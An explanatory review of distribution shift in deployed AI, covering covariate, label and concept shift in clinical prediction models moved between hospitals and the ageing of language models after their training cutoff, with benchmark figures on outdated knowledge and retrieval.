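# Distribution shift in deployed AI models: ageing over time and transfer of medical models to low-resource hospitals

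## What distribution shift is and how its effects are measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed until someone retrains or replaces it. Meanwhile, diseases spread and recede, treatments improve, governments change, and a hospital may adopt a model built in another. Shift that builds up over time after training is called temporal drift. Moving a model to a different place can also cause shift immediately.

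A ChatGPT error in January 2026 illustrates the effect of time. Hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several AI systems about the event, and ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, that version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, meaning that its training data contained little or nothing from after that date. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

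In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of location by taking a British model that detects COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs and running it in two Vietnamese hospitals. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its score fell from about 0.8 in Oxford to below 0.6 in Vietnam.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

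Let x stand for the input (a patient's test results, or a question typed to a chatbot) and y for the outcome or correct answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, it can be split in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the chance of each outcome for a given input. P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among cases that share an outcome. The main kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

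**Covariate shift** changes P(x) but leaves P(y | x) the same. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses age and diabetes to predict heart attacks and similar events over ten years, and is moved from a general practice to a diabetes clinic. Many more of the clinic's patients have diabetes, but a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk in either place. A language example would be a program that learns to sort customer messages into complaints and praise from formal emails, and is then used on text messages. The wording would change, but any given message would still have the same label.

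**Label shift** changes P(y) but not P(x | y). In medicine, this means that only disease prevalence changes. For a model that detects strokes on brain scans, a larger share of the scans will show strokes at a specialist stroke centre than at an ordinary hospital, but under pure label shift the strokes look the same at both. Label shift also occurs in spam filtering if spam rises from a tenth of incoming email to half while the kinds of spam and genuine email stay the same.

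**Concept shift** changes P(y | x), so the same input has a different correct answer or carries a different risk. For example, the correct answer to "Has the United States captured Maduro?" changed from no to yes after the raid. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, a two-way classification task in which the probabilities of the two answers swap. The inputs look the same as before, so nobody could detect the change from them alone.

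A medical example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Better surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had probably lowered the risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics.

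The EuroSCORE figures reflect covariate shift as well as the concept shift that reduced deaths. The formula was fixed, so its average prediction could rise only because the patients had changed: they were older, and more of them had recently had a heart attack.

Several kinds of shift often occur together. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 12,024 skin cases from the United States and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. The two groups of patients differed in age, in the mix of skin conditions among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images among patients who also shared a condition. The largest gap in the model's accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the United States and 12.86 in Colombia.

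Statisticians have responded with broader assumptions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies one that covers covariate and label shift together. Under this assumption, the ratio of the new to the old probability of any pair (x, y) equals a factor that depends only on x times a factor that depends only on y. The pure kinds of shift remain useful because each gives a definite prediction of which performance measures should change.

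### Measures of performance

Most clinical prediction models output a risk between 0 and 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual performance measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

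Doctors need a threshold to turn a risk into a decision. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women as high risk, and 414 of them had cancer. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer. Four measures follow:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
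- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 414 of 578, or 72%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are free of it: 296 of 316, or 94%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for patients with and without the disease, but nobody knows the true diagnosis when the model runs. When the model flags a patient, the doctor wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The choice of threshold is a medical judgement. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and a hospital short of surgeons might choose a different threshold.

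AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so it can be high even when the risks themselves are useless. If every ADNEX risk were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

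Calibration covers that gap. It is the agreement between predicted and observed risk: of all patients given a risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to have the condition. Two numbers summarise it, and both come from fitting the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk,

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)).

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.5, with a at 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. The calibration intercept is a when b is held at 1, and its ideal value is 0. A positive intercept means the model underestimates risk on average, and a negative intercept means it overestimates risk. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to ideal, but an intercept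 of 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than expected from its predicted risks. Taken at face value, that intercept means that patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 20%.

### What a change of prevalence can and cannot do

Pure label shift changes the prevalence of a disease, P(y = 1), but not the distribution of features x among patients with the disease or among those without it. Van Amsterdam proves that it therefore leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUROC unchanged. If f(x) is the model's risk score and t is the threshold, sensitivity is P(f(x) > t | y = 1), which depends only on patients with the disease, and specificity is P(f(x) ≤ t | y = 0), which depends only on patients without it. AUROC compares the scores of one random patient from each group, so it doesn't depend on prevalence either.

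Positive predictive value does depend on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% is used on 2,000 patients in each of two hospitals. The prevalence of COVID-19 is 74.7% in the first, as in Yang and colleagues' data from one of the Vietnamese hospitals, and 5% in the second, which is close to the prevalence at two of the British sites. The sensitivity is the target Yang and colleagues used when setting their threshold, and the specificity is an assumption.

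| Of 2,000 patients | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 74.7% |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 100 | 1,494 |
| Correctly flagged | 85 | 1,270 |
| Without the disease | 1,900 | 506 |
| Wrongly flagged | 380 | 101 |
| Positive predictive value | 85 of 465 = 18% | 1,270 of 1,371 = 93% |
| Negative predictive value | 1,520 of 1,535 = 99% | 405 of 629 = 64% |

At the first hospital, more than four in five flags are wrong, but an unflagged patient almost certainly does not have the disease. At the second, flags are nearly always right, but more than a third of unflagged patients have the disease. The model distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones equally well at both hospitals, but a doctor who moved from one to the other and trusted its results in the same way would make serious mistakes.

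Calibration also changes. Under pure label shift, every patient's true odds of disease are multiplied by the same factor, which is the new odds of disease in the population divided by the old. If prevalence rises from 5% to 74.7%, that factor is about 56. When a model that was well calibrated at the first hospital predicts a 10% risk for a patient at the second, the real risk is about 86%. The calibration slope stays at 1 and the intercept rises from 0 to about 4.

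Any summary score that includes positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, so some reported failures are hard to interpret. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a chest X-ray system whose F1 score, an average of positive predictive value and sensitivity, fell from 0.831 to 0.653 at a Vietnamese general hospital. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of its training set and 27.9% of the films at the hospital. For the imaginary model in the table, that change in prevalence alone would lower F1 from 0.82 to 0.72. The types of X-ray equipment also differed, so it is impossible to tell from the F1 score alone how much worse the system had become at reading films.

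AUROC is better at showing whether something other than prevalence has changed, because a change in prevalence alone would not lower it by more than chance. The high prevalence in the Vietnamese hospitals therefore cannot by itself explain the British model's poor result there.

Covariate shift has roughly the opposite effect. A perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when only P(x) changes, provided the training data included every kind of patient found in the new setting. Its AUROC may rise or fall, because similar patients are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC dropped from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new patients. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, so the new patients' greater similarity to one another explained about a third of the drop.

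*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows why a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between care settings, although introductory statistics often treats them as fixed. Many diseases vary in severity, so a test developed on patients whom doctors already suspected of a disease will usually have lower sensitivity, and higher specificity, when used to screen the general public. P(x | y) has then changed along with P(y), so this is no longer pure label shift.

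Van Amsterdam also looked for the predicted pattern in 1,170 published tests of cardiovascular models on new data. He expected AUROC to be steadier for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones. A new case mix (the blend of diseases, severities and patient types a hospital sees) tends to act as label shift in diagnosis, where the disease causes the findings, and as covariate shift in prognosis, where present characteristics help cause a future outcome. The relative change in AUROC did vary about eight times as much for prognostic models. But only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models, and the data contained no calibration figures, so he could not test the theory's predictions about calibration.

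### Internal, temporal and external validation

Validation means measuring a finished model's performance. What it can reveal about shift depends on where the test patients come from.

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population that supplied the training data, by holding some back or by repeatedly resampling the whole set. It detects overfitting well, where a model has learned accidental details of its training data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend resampling over a single random split, which wastes data when the set is small. Neither method can reveal that a model relies on a local peculiarity, because the test patients share it. One hip fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78 on randomly held-back X-rays. This fell to 0.52, barely above chance, when researchers compared patients with and without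 fractures who were matched on personal characteristics and on hospital details such as scanner model and the priority of the order.

Temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same institution. It can show whether performance has changed since training, which makes it the natural check for temporal drift. It provides little evidence about performance at other hospitals, since much of the equipment and many local habits stay the same. It also cannot guarantee performance after the last patient in the test. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found that four clinical systems lost calibration after deployment despite acceptable results beforehand.

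External validation tests a model on patients from an institution that supplied no training data. (Some authors also count temporal validation as external, which blurs the difference between a change of time and a change of place.) It is the only one of these checks that directly tests a move to another hospital, but a good result at one hospital may not hold at the next. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022, *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*) trained models at each of ten American hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care, then tested them at the others. The middle half of the AUROC values fell in a fairly narrow range, 0.777 to 0.832, while the middle half of the calibration slopes ran from 0.725 to 0.983.

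The spread can be much wider across countries. A COVID-19 mortality model tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries had a pooled AUROC of 0.77, but its expected AUROC at a new site ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths could plausibly range from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. A hospital considering such a model would learn more from testing it on its own patients than from the pooled AUROC.

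### High-resource and low-resource settings

A low-resource setting is a place of care that is short of staff, equipment, drugs, money or digital records. A high-resource setting has a dependable supply of them. The difference matters for distribution shift because resources affect which patients reach a hospital, which tests and treatment they receive, and how much of this is recorded in a form a model can use.

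Researchers often use national income as a stand-in for a hospital's resources, and Yang and colleagues compare a high-income country with a lower-middle-income one. But resources also vary within countries. *User-centered design and related participatory approaches in digital health innovations*, a plan for a review of digital health projects, includes underserved populations in high-income countries if a project was meant to address a shortage of resources or a barrier to care, but not solely because they are rural or have low incomes. Hospitals in a poorer country may also be unrepresentative of that country. The two Vietnamese hospitals were specialist centres for infectious disease that took the most severe COVID-19 cases, which is why prevalence there was so high.

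## How a language model falls behind after training

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions. The model stops gaining information when training ends. After that, it can receive newer text only in a question or through retrieval, which means looking up documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Language and the world keep changing, and different changes cause different errors.

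The simplest change is that new words and names appear. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) found that about 27% of the distinct words in each month of a large news collection had never appeared in their model's training text. Most distinct words are rare, so the new ones make up a much smaller share of running text, but a few, such as "COVID-19", matter a great deal.

Other words stay in the language while their use changes. A model whose training text ended in 2017 would connect the name Pompeo with the CIA, but Mike Pompeo became US Secretary of State the next year. Lazaridou and colleagues' model did badly on his name and on terms such as "BlackLivesMatter", which people had begun to discuss differently.

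Facts also change. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had set that level as its limit in February 2024. The model relied on older American standards, which allow more lead, and gave no hint that its information might be out of date. Medical guidelines can go out of date in the same way.

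Finally, some events are missing from the training text, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. With no answer to repeat, the model may respond that it has no information, guess, or deny that the event happened. A replaced fact, which is a case of concept shift, is harder to notice because plenty of training text supports the old answer.

### Perplexity on later text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has N words, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each word just before it appeared, then

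perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick each word from 20 equally likely ones.

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is 10. A year later a newspaper prints the same sentence with a new minister's name as the last word, and the model gives that name a probability of 1 in 1,600. The perplexity doubles to 20, although the model predicts the other three words as well as before.

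Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind measured ageing by comparing the perplexity of two models with the same design, trained on equal amounts of text. One model's text ended in September 2017, while the control's also included text from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years, none of which the control had seen. The researchers used a control because comparing one model's perplexity on January's news with its perplexity on December's could mislead, since some months have longer articles and longer articles raise perplexity.

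| Test documents | Perplexity of control | Perplexity of model ending in 2017 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

On the larger news collection, the typical probability the model gave to the correct word fell from about 5.4% to 4.7%. The gap between the two models also widened as the test documents became more recent, as expected with temporal drift.

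The differences between the rows are harder to interpret because the share of the control's training text that came from the test period varied, from 34.8% in the larger news collection to 6.3% in the smaller one. This gave the control a much bigger advantage in the larger collection, so the 16% does not show that its news aged more than twice as fast as the smaller collection's.

Predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words that were new or had become much more common. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, compared with 22 on the smaller news collection as a whole. When one of them first appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. At its second appearance, perplexity fell to 76 if the first was still within the text the model could refer back to, because the model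 could copy the word. If the first appearance was outside that text, perplexity at the second was above 2,700.

Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held particular government posts in 2019, and accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training text ended earlier. In a separate test, they gave two models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them. One model's training text ended in 2008 and the other's in 2009. Both had an F1 score of 0.47, which suggests that an older model can read a new article about as well as a newer model can.

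Making the model 60% larger lowered its perplexity by 5.5% but did not slow its ageing. By the end of 2019, the smaller control outperformed the larger model that lacked recent text. Both models were very small by current standards (287 million and 448 million parameters), so the experiment is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger, although size alone cannot give any model the name of someone who took office after it was trained.

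### Some tasks age much faster than others

A company cannot tell from a rise in perplexity how much worse its product has become. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured how performance on eight practical tasks changes when the training data and test data come from different dates, which they call temporal misalignment. The tasks used tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews.

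They took GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained separate copies on labelled examples from different periods. Each copy then took the same test. Keeping the test fixed mattered, because otherwise a fall in score might only mean that the later examples were harder. They summarised each task by the average number of points lost for each period that separated training from testing:

| Task | Average loss per period |
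|---|---|
| Identify the party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Identify which of three publishers ran a news article | 5.46 |
| Summarise a news article | 1.38 |
| Identify how a news article frames its subject | 0.98 |
| Decide whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organisation | 0.96 |
| Predict the star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

The periods differed in length between tasks, and summarization was scored differently from the rest, so only large differences in the table are meaningful. Over five years, the drop in score ranged from about 1 point for Yelp reviews to as much as 40 for politicians' tweets. Yelp reviewers' vocabulary changed little, and a complaint about cold food presumably meant the same thing in 2019 as in 2013.

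The tweets show how several kinds of shift can combine. A model trained on labelled tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 out of 100 on tweets from 2020, while one trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, which is label shift. There was probably concept shift too, because an attack on the president was more likely to come from a Republican in 2015, under Barack Obama, and from a Democrat in 2020, under Donald Trump.

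Performance also fell on text older than the training data. The model trained on 2020 tweets scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, compared with 91.4 for the model trained on 2015 tweets. Newer training data can therefore make a model worse at handling old material, which matters for work with archives or past legal cases.

Both Twitter tasks used the same kind of text, yet one aged about eight times as fast as the other, so changes in the language of Twitter cannot explain the difference by themselves. Most of the decline came from the old labels, since continued pretraining (here, further general training on tweets from 2020) raised the 2015 model's score on 2020 tweets only from 48.4 to 50.8.

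In these two studies, the researchers chose the training periods, so they knew exactly how old each model was. Users of commercial chatbots usually have only a date that the developer has announced. Much of the later research is about what such a date means.

### Why a cutoff is not one date

A developer that announces a 2023 cutoff normally means that it last gathered training text in 2023, but the model's information on some subjects may be older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a model with a 2023 cutoff for tax advice, when the model reflects the 2022 version of the tax code.

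To measure this gap, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated a model's perplexity on each month's versions. The model best predicts the versions from the month with the lowest perplexity, and they call that month its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For three models trained on a public collection called the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model predicted the 2019 versions best. Falcon-RW did best on versions from around January 2020, although its training data included web pages up to February 2023. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the data still contained Wikipedia text that other websites had copied.

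Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. First, language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new release of the archive contains much old text. Second, developers' methods for removing duplicates often miss near-duplicates, such as two versions of an article that differ by a few edits, so the old versions of a page may together outnumber the current one.

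Low perplexity on old Wikipedia pages is a poor guide to when a developer stopped collecting text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used perplexity to estimate the cutoff dates of 13 models that had not yet received instruction training, and the estimates were off by an average of 2.71 years. They got closer by giving each model the words "In [year] there" and checking whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb, such as "was", or a present or future one, such as "is" or "will". The first year for which the present and future forms became more likely differed from the true cutoff by an average of 0.85 years.

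The better estimate does not refute Cheng and colleagues, because the two methods measure different things. Verb tense reflects how writers in general refer to a year. Wikipedia perplexity shows which version of a set of articles influenced the model most, and the date of that version may be more useful to someone who wants a fact from one of those articles.

Asking the model for the date is even less reliable. Van Adrichem and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. Before instruction training, both versions gave scattered answers when asked for the current year. Afterwards, both consistently gave 2023, the most common year in the instruction data. In 94.6% of trials, stating a different year in the prompt changed the year that instruction-trained models gave, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. A chatbot can therefore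 give today's date correctly while its other predictions still reflect an earlier date.

### Measured and declared cutoffs

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's word probabilities, which companies often keep private, but LLMLagBench needs only the model's answers. To build it, Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Łódź collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted beforehand. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024.

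Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another language model compared the answers with the correct ones and scored them from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm called PELT then placed the scores in date order and looked for points where the average changed abruptly. It chooses the set of breaks that minimises

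misfit within each segment + a penalty for each break,

so it adds a break only when this improves the fit enough to justify the penalty. The method does not assume in advance that there is only one cutoff.

Many models had two breaks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on those from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. It declined to answer 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 matches the second break but not the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a smaller amount of newer text.

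The full results give some reason to doubt that explanation, because at least eleven models from nine companies had an early break in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many companies changed their training data at the same point. The questions about later events may be harder, or the web may contain less text about those events. Some models, including xAI's Grok 3, had no break at that date, which is evidence against the questions being harder. The benchmark shows that these models' knowledge became thinner in stages, but it cannot establish the cause.

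A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its training data extend past that date. A measured break in performance may then reflect these refusals rather than the end of the data.

The table compares the declared cutoff with the last measured break for six models released in 2024 and 2025. The lags are in months, calculated from the release dates that Pęzik and colleagues list.

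| Model | Released | Declared cutoff | Last measured break | Lag from declared cutoff | Lag from measured break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | Aug 2024 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Dec 2024 | Jun 2024 | Jun 2024 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | Aug 2024 | Mar 2024 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Jan 2025 | Dec 2024 | 4 | 5 |
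| GPT-OSS-120B | Aug 2025 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 | 13 | 23 |

The measured cutoffs of four of the six models are within about a month of their declared dates, including exact matches for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The measured cutoff of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, was almost two years before its release. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. It also attempted about two-thirds of the questions about events after its measured cutoff, so a user would have had little warning that its knowledge was out of date.

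Newer models have later cutoffs. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the lag between cutoff and release is only the minimum age of a model's information, which keeps ageing for as long as people use the model. The version of ChatGPT that denied Maduro's capture was 16 months past its cutoff at the time.

### Do scores fall after the cutoff?

A model should do worse on questions about material published after its cutoff. Researchers often rely on this when they look for contamination, where a test's questions or answers have leaked into the training data. If scores drop sharply after the cutoff, they suspect the model memorised some of the earlier answers.

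Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found a case where the drop did not occur. They used o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers published from May 2023 to June 2025. Each question had a single correct answer that took several steps to reach. They tested eight models from four companies on the questions, without web search. In physics, every model did better on questions from papers published after its training cutoff, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Across both subjects, the average rise was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.8.

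They then took 400 of the papers, removed five important terms from each abstract, and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks. This time scores fell after the cutoff:

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49.7% | 49.0% | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.2% | 32.7% | −1.5 |

These drops are small, and Llama 4 Scout improved slightly under one alternative scoring method. Three older models had larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers.

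The form of the question explains much of the contrast. A question about a theorem usually states the definitions and conditions needed to work out the answer, and the answer doesn't change over time, so a capable model can solve it without having seen the paper. Filling a blank in an abstract depends more on the exact wording, which gives an advantage to a model that has seen the text.

Zhang and colleagues looked for direct evidence of this in OLMo 2, using 40 papers that they knew were in its training data. For each answer, they searched a sample of 10,000 training documents and estimated which had influenced it most. The correct paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions written by a language model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that rewriting a question makes memorised text much less useful.

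Rewriting had a weaker effect on questions about news. It can hide a memorised sentence, but it cannot help a model work out facts such as who won an election. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's record of current events, then had o4-mini rewrite them without changing the answers. GPT-4o mini's score fell by 7.6 points after its cutoff on the original questions and by 5.0 on the rewritten ones. GPT-4's score fell by 1.0 point on the originals but rose by 2.8 on the rewritten ones.

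The two results are compatible because a model can keep its ability to reason about new material while its information about the world goes out of date. Lazaridou and colleagues found much the same when they supplied the article along with the question. A stable score on mathematics problems is not evidence that a chatbot is up to date on drug prices or tax law.

The study also shows that a change in question difficulty can easily be mistaken for a change in the model. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why scores rose after the cutoff, but suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, which would make later questions easier. Easier questions could hide some real decay. Testing a control model like Lazaridou and colleagues', with the same design but newer training text, would show whether the questions had become easier. Researchers can rarely build such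 a control for a commercial model, because two versions released a year apart usually differ in much more than their training dates.

Kim and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked language models to identify fabricated references in scientific papers, a task where unfamiliar material can look false. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 as fabricated, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models they tested wrongly flagged between 60% and 89% of the recent papers. ChatGPT made a similar mistake about Maduro when it treated an event missing from its training data as one that had not happened.

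Two Anthropic models with later cutoffs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrongly flagged only 12% and 7% of the recent papers, about the same as for older ones. Kim and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models' training data may have included records of those papers. Reminding a model of its cutoff reduced false alarms, but mainly because the model then gave no verdict.

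### Answering with outdated law

Law is a useful test of replaced facts because an amendment takes effect on an exact date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses questions about German statutes, written with the help of a language model and checked by legal experts. In 115 of the questions, the correct answer depends on an amendment made after 1 November 2024.

One example is a tenant who receives notice to leave in February 2025 and objects by email. German law required a signed written objection until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025. A model that applied the old rule would wrongly tell the tenant that the objection was invalid.

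Prior and colleagues tested two models whose training data ended before the amendments. Without search or any legal texts, the models gave these results:

| | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct conclusion | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| Fully correct version of the law | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Fully correct reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals, out of 115 | 0 | 22 |

Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the percentages in the table count only perfect scores. ChatGPT-5.1's reasoning averaged about 0.2 and Claude Sonnet 3.7's about 0.1, so some answers were partly right. A legal expert who scored 192 answers from across the study largely agreed with the automatic scores.

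Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those right, but both models did worse. Refusals explain part of Claude's low score, but ChatGPT-5.1 never refused. Its score is what one would expect if it often applied the old rule, which gives the wrong answer wherever an amendment has reversed the outcome.

Both models had instructions to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if they had too little information. In this test they received no texts, so refusing every question would have been reasonable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused to answer nearly a fifth of the questions. Prior and colleagues conclude that the models rarely signalled uncertainty, which is true only of ChatGPT-5.1.

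Missing information was the main cause of the errors. When retrieval supplied the version of the law in force on the relevant date, both models reached a fully correct conclusion more than 80% of the time. Even then, only about half of the answers received full marks for reasoning, so the 0% scores without the legal text partly reflect strict grading.

A newer model would not remove the problem, because courts often have to apply the law as it stood when something happened. Another 113 questions therefore required an earlier version of a statute. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. This was unlawful then, but the law changed in August 2017 to allow it. Without outside texts, three newer models (ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) reached a fully correct conclusion on 35% to 50% of these questions,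 but received full marks for using the correct version of the law on only 12% to 35%.

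## Keeping a language model up to date

A developer can supply newer documents with each question (retrieval), train the model further on newer text, edit individual facts in it, or replace it. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. The other three methods change some or all of them, which can also change answers that were previously correct.

### Retrieval and the decision to search

Retrieval needs no retraining, and a correction can take effect as soon as someone publishes it. It is also cheap. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic charge about one cent per web search, before the cost of processing the extra text. But the system must decide to search, write a good query, pick a current page and base its answer on that page.

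The latest version of Kale's study reports tests from August 2026. Kale adapted 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. Each model could search up to twice with its built-in tool. In a second test, a separate program searched Google for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

| Model | Answered without searching | Correct, built-in search | Correct, separate search program |
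|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 7.9% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.1% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Every answer given without a search was wrong, but missed searches explain at most 12.5 points of a gap of 19 to 25 points, so most of the difference must come from later steps. Kale chose questions that a normal search would answer in its first one or two results. This suits the separate program, whose advantage might be smaller on harder questions.

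The wording of a question affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed to be later than the models' training data. GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. When a news question contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", they searched 98% to 99% of the time. Without a clue, GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 77%.

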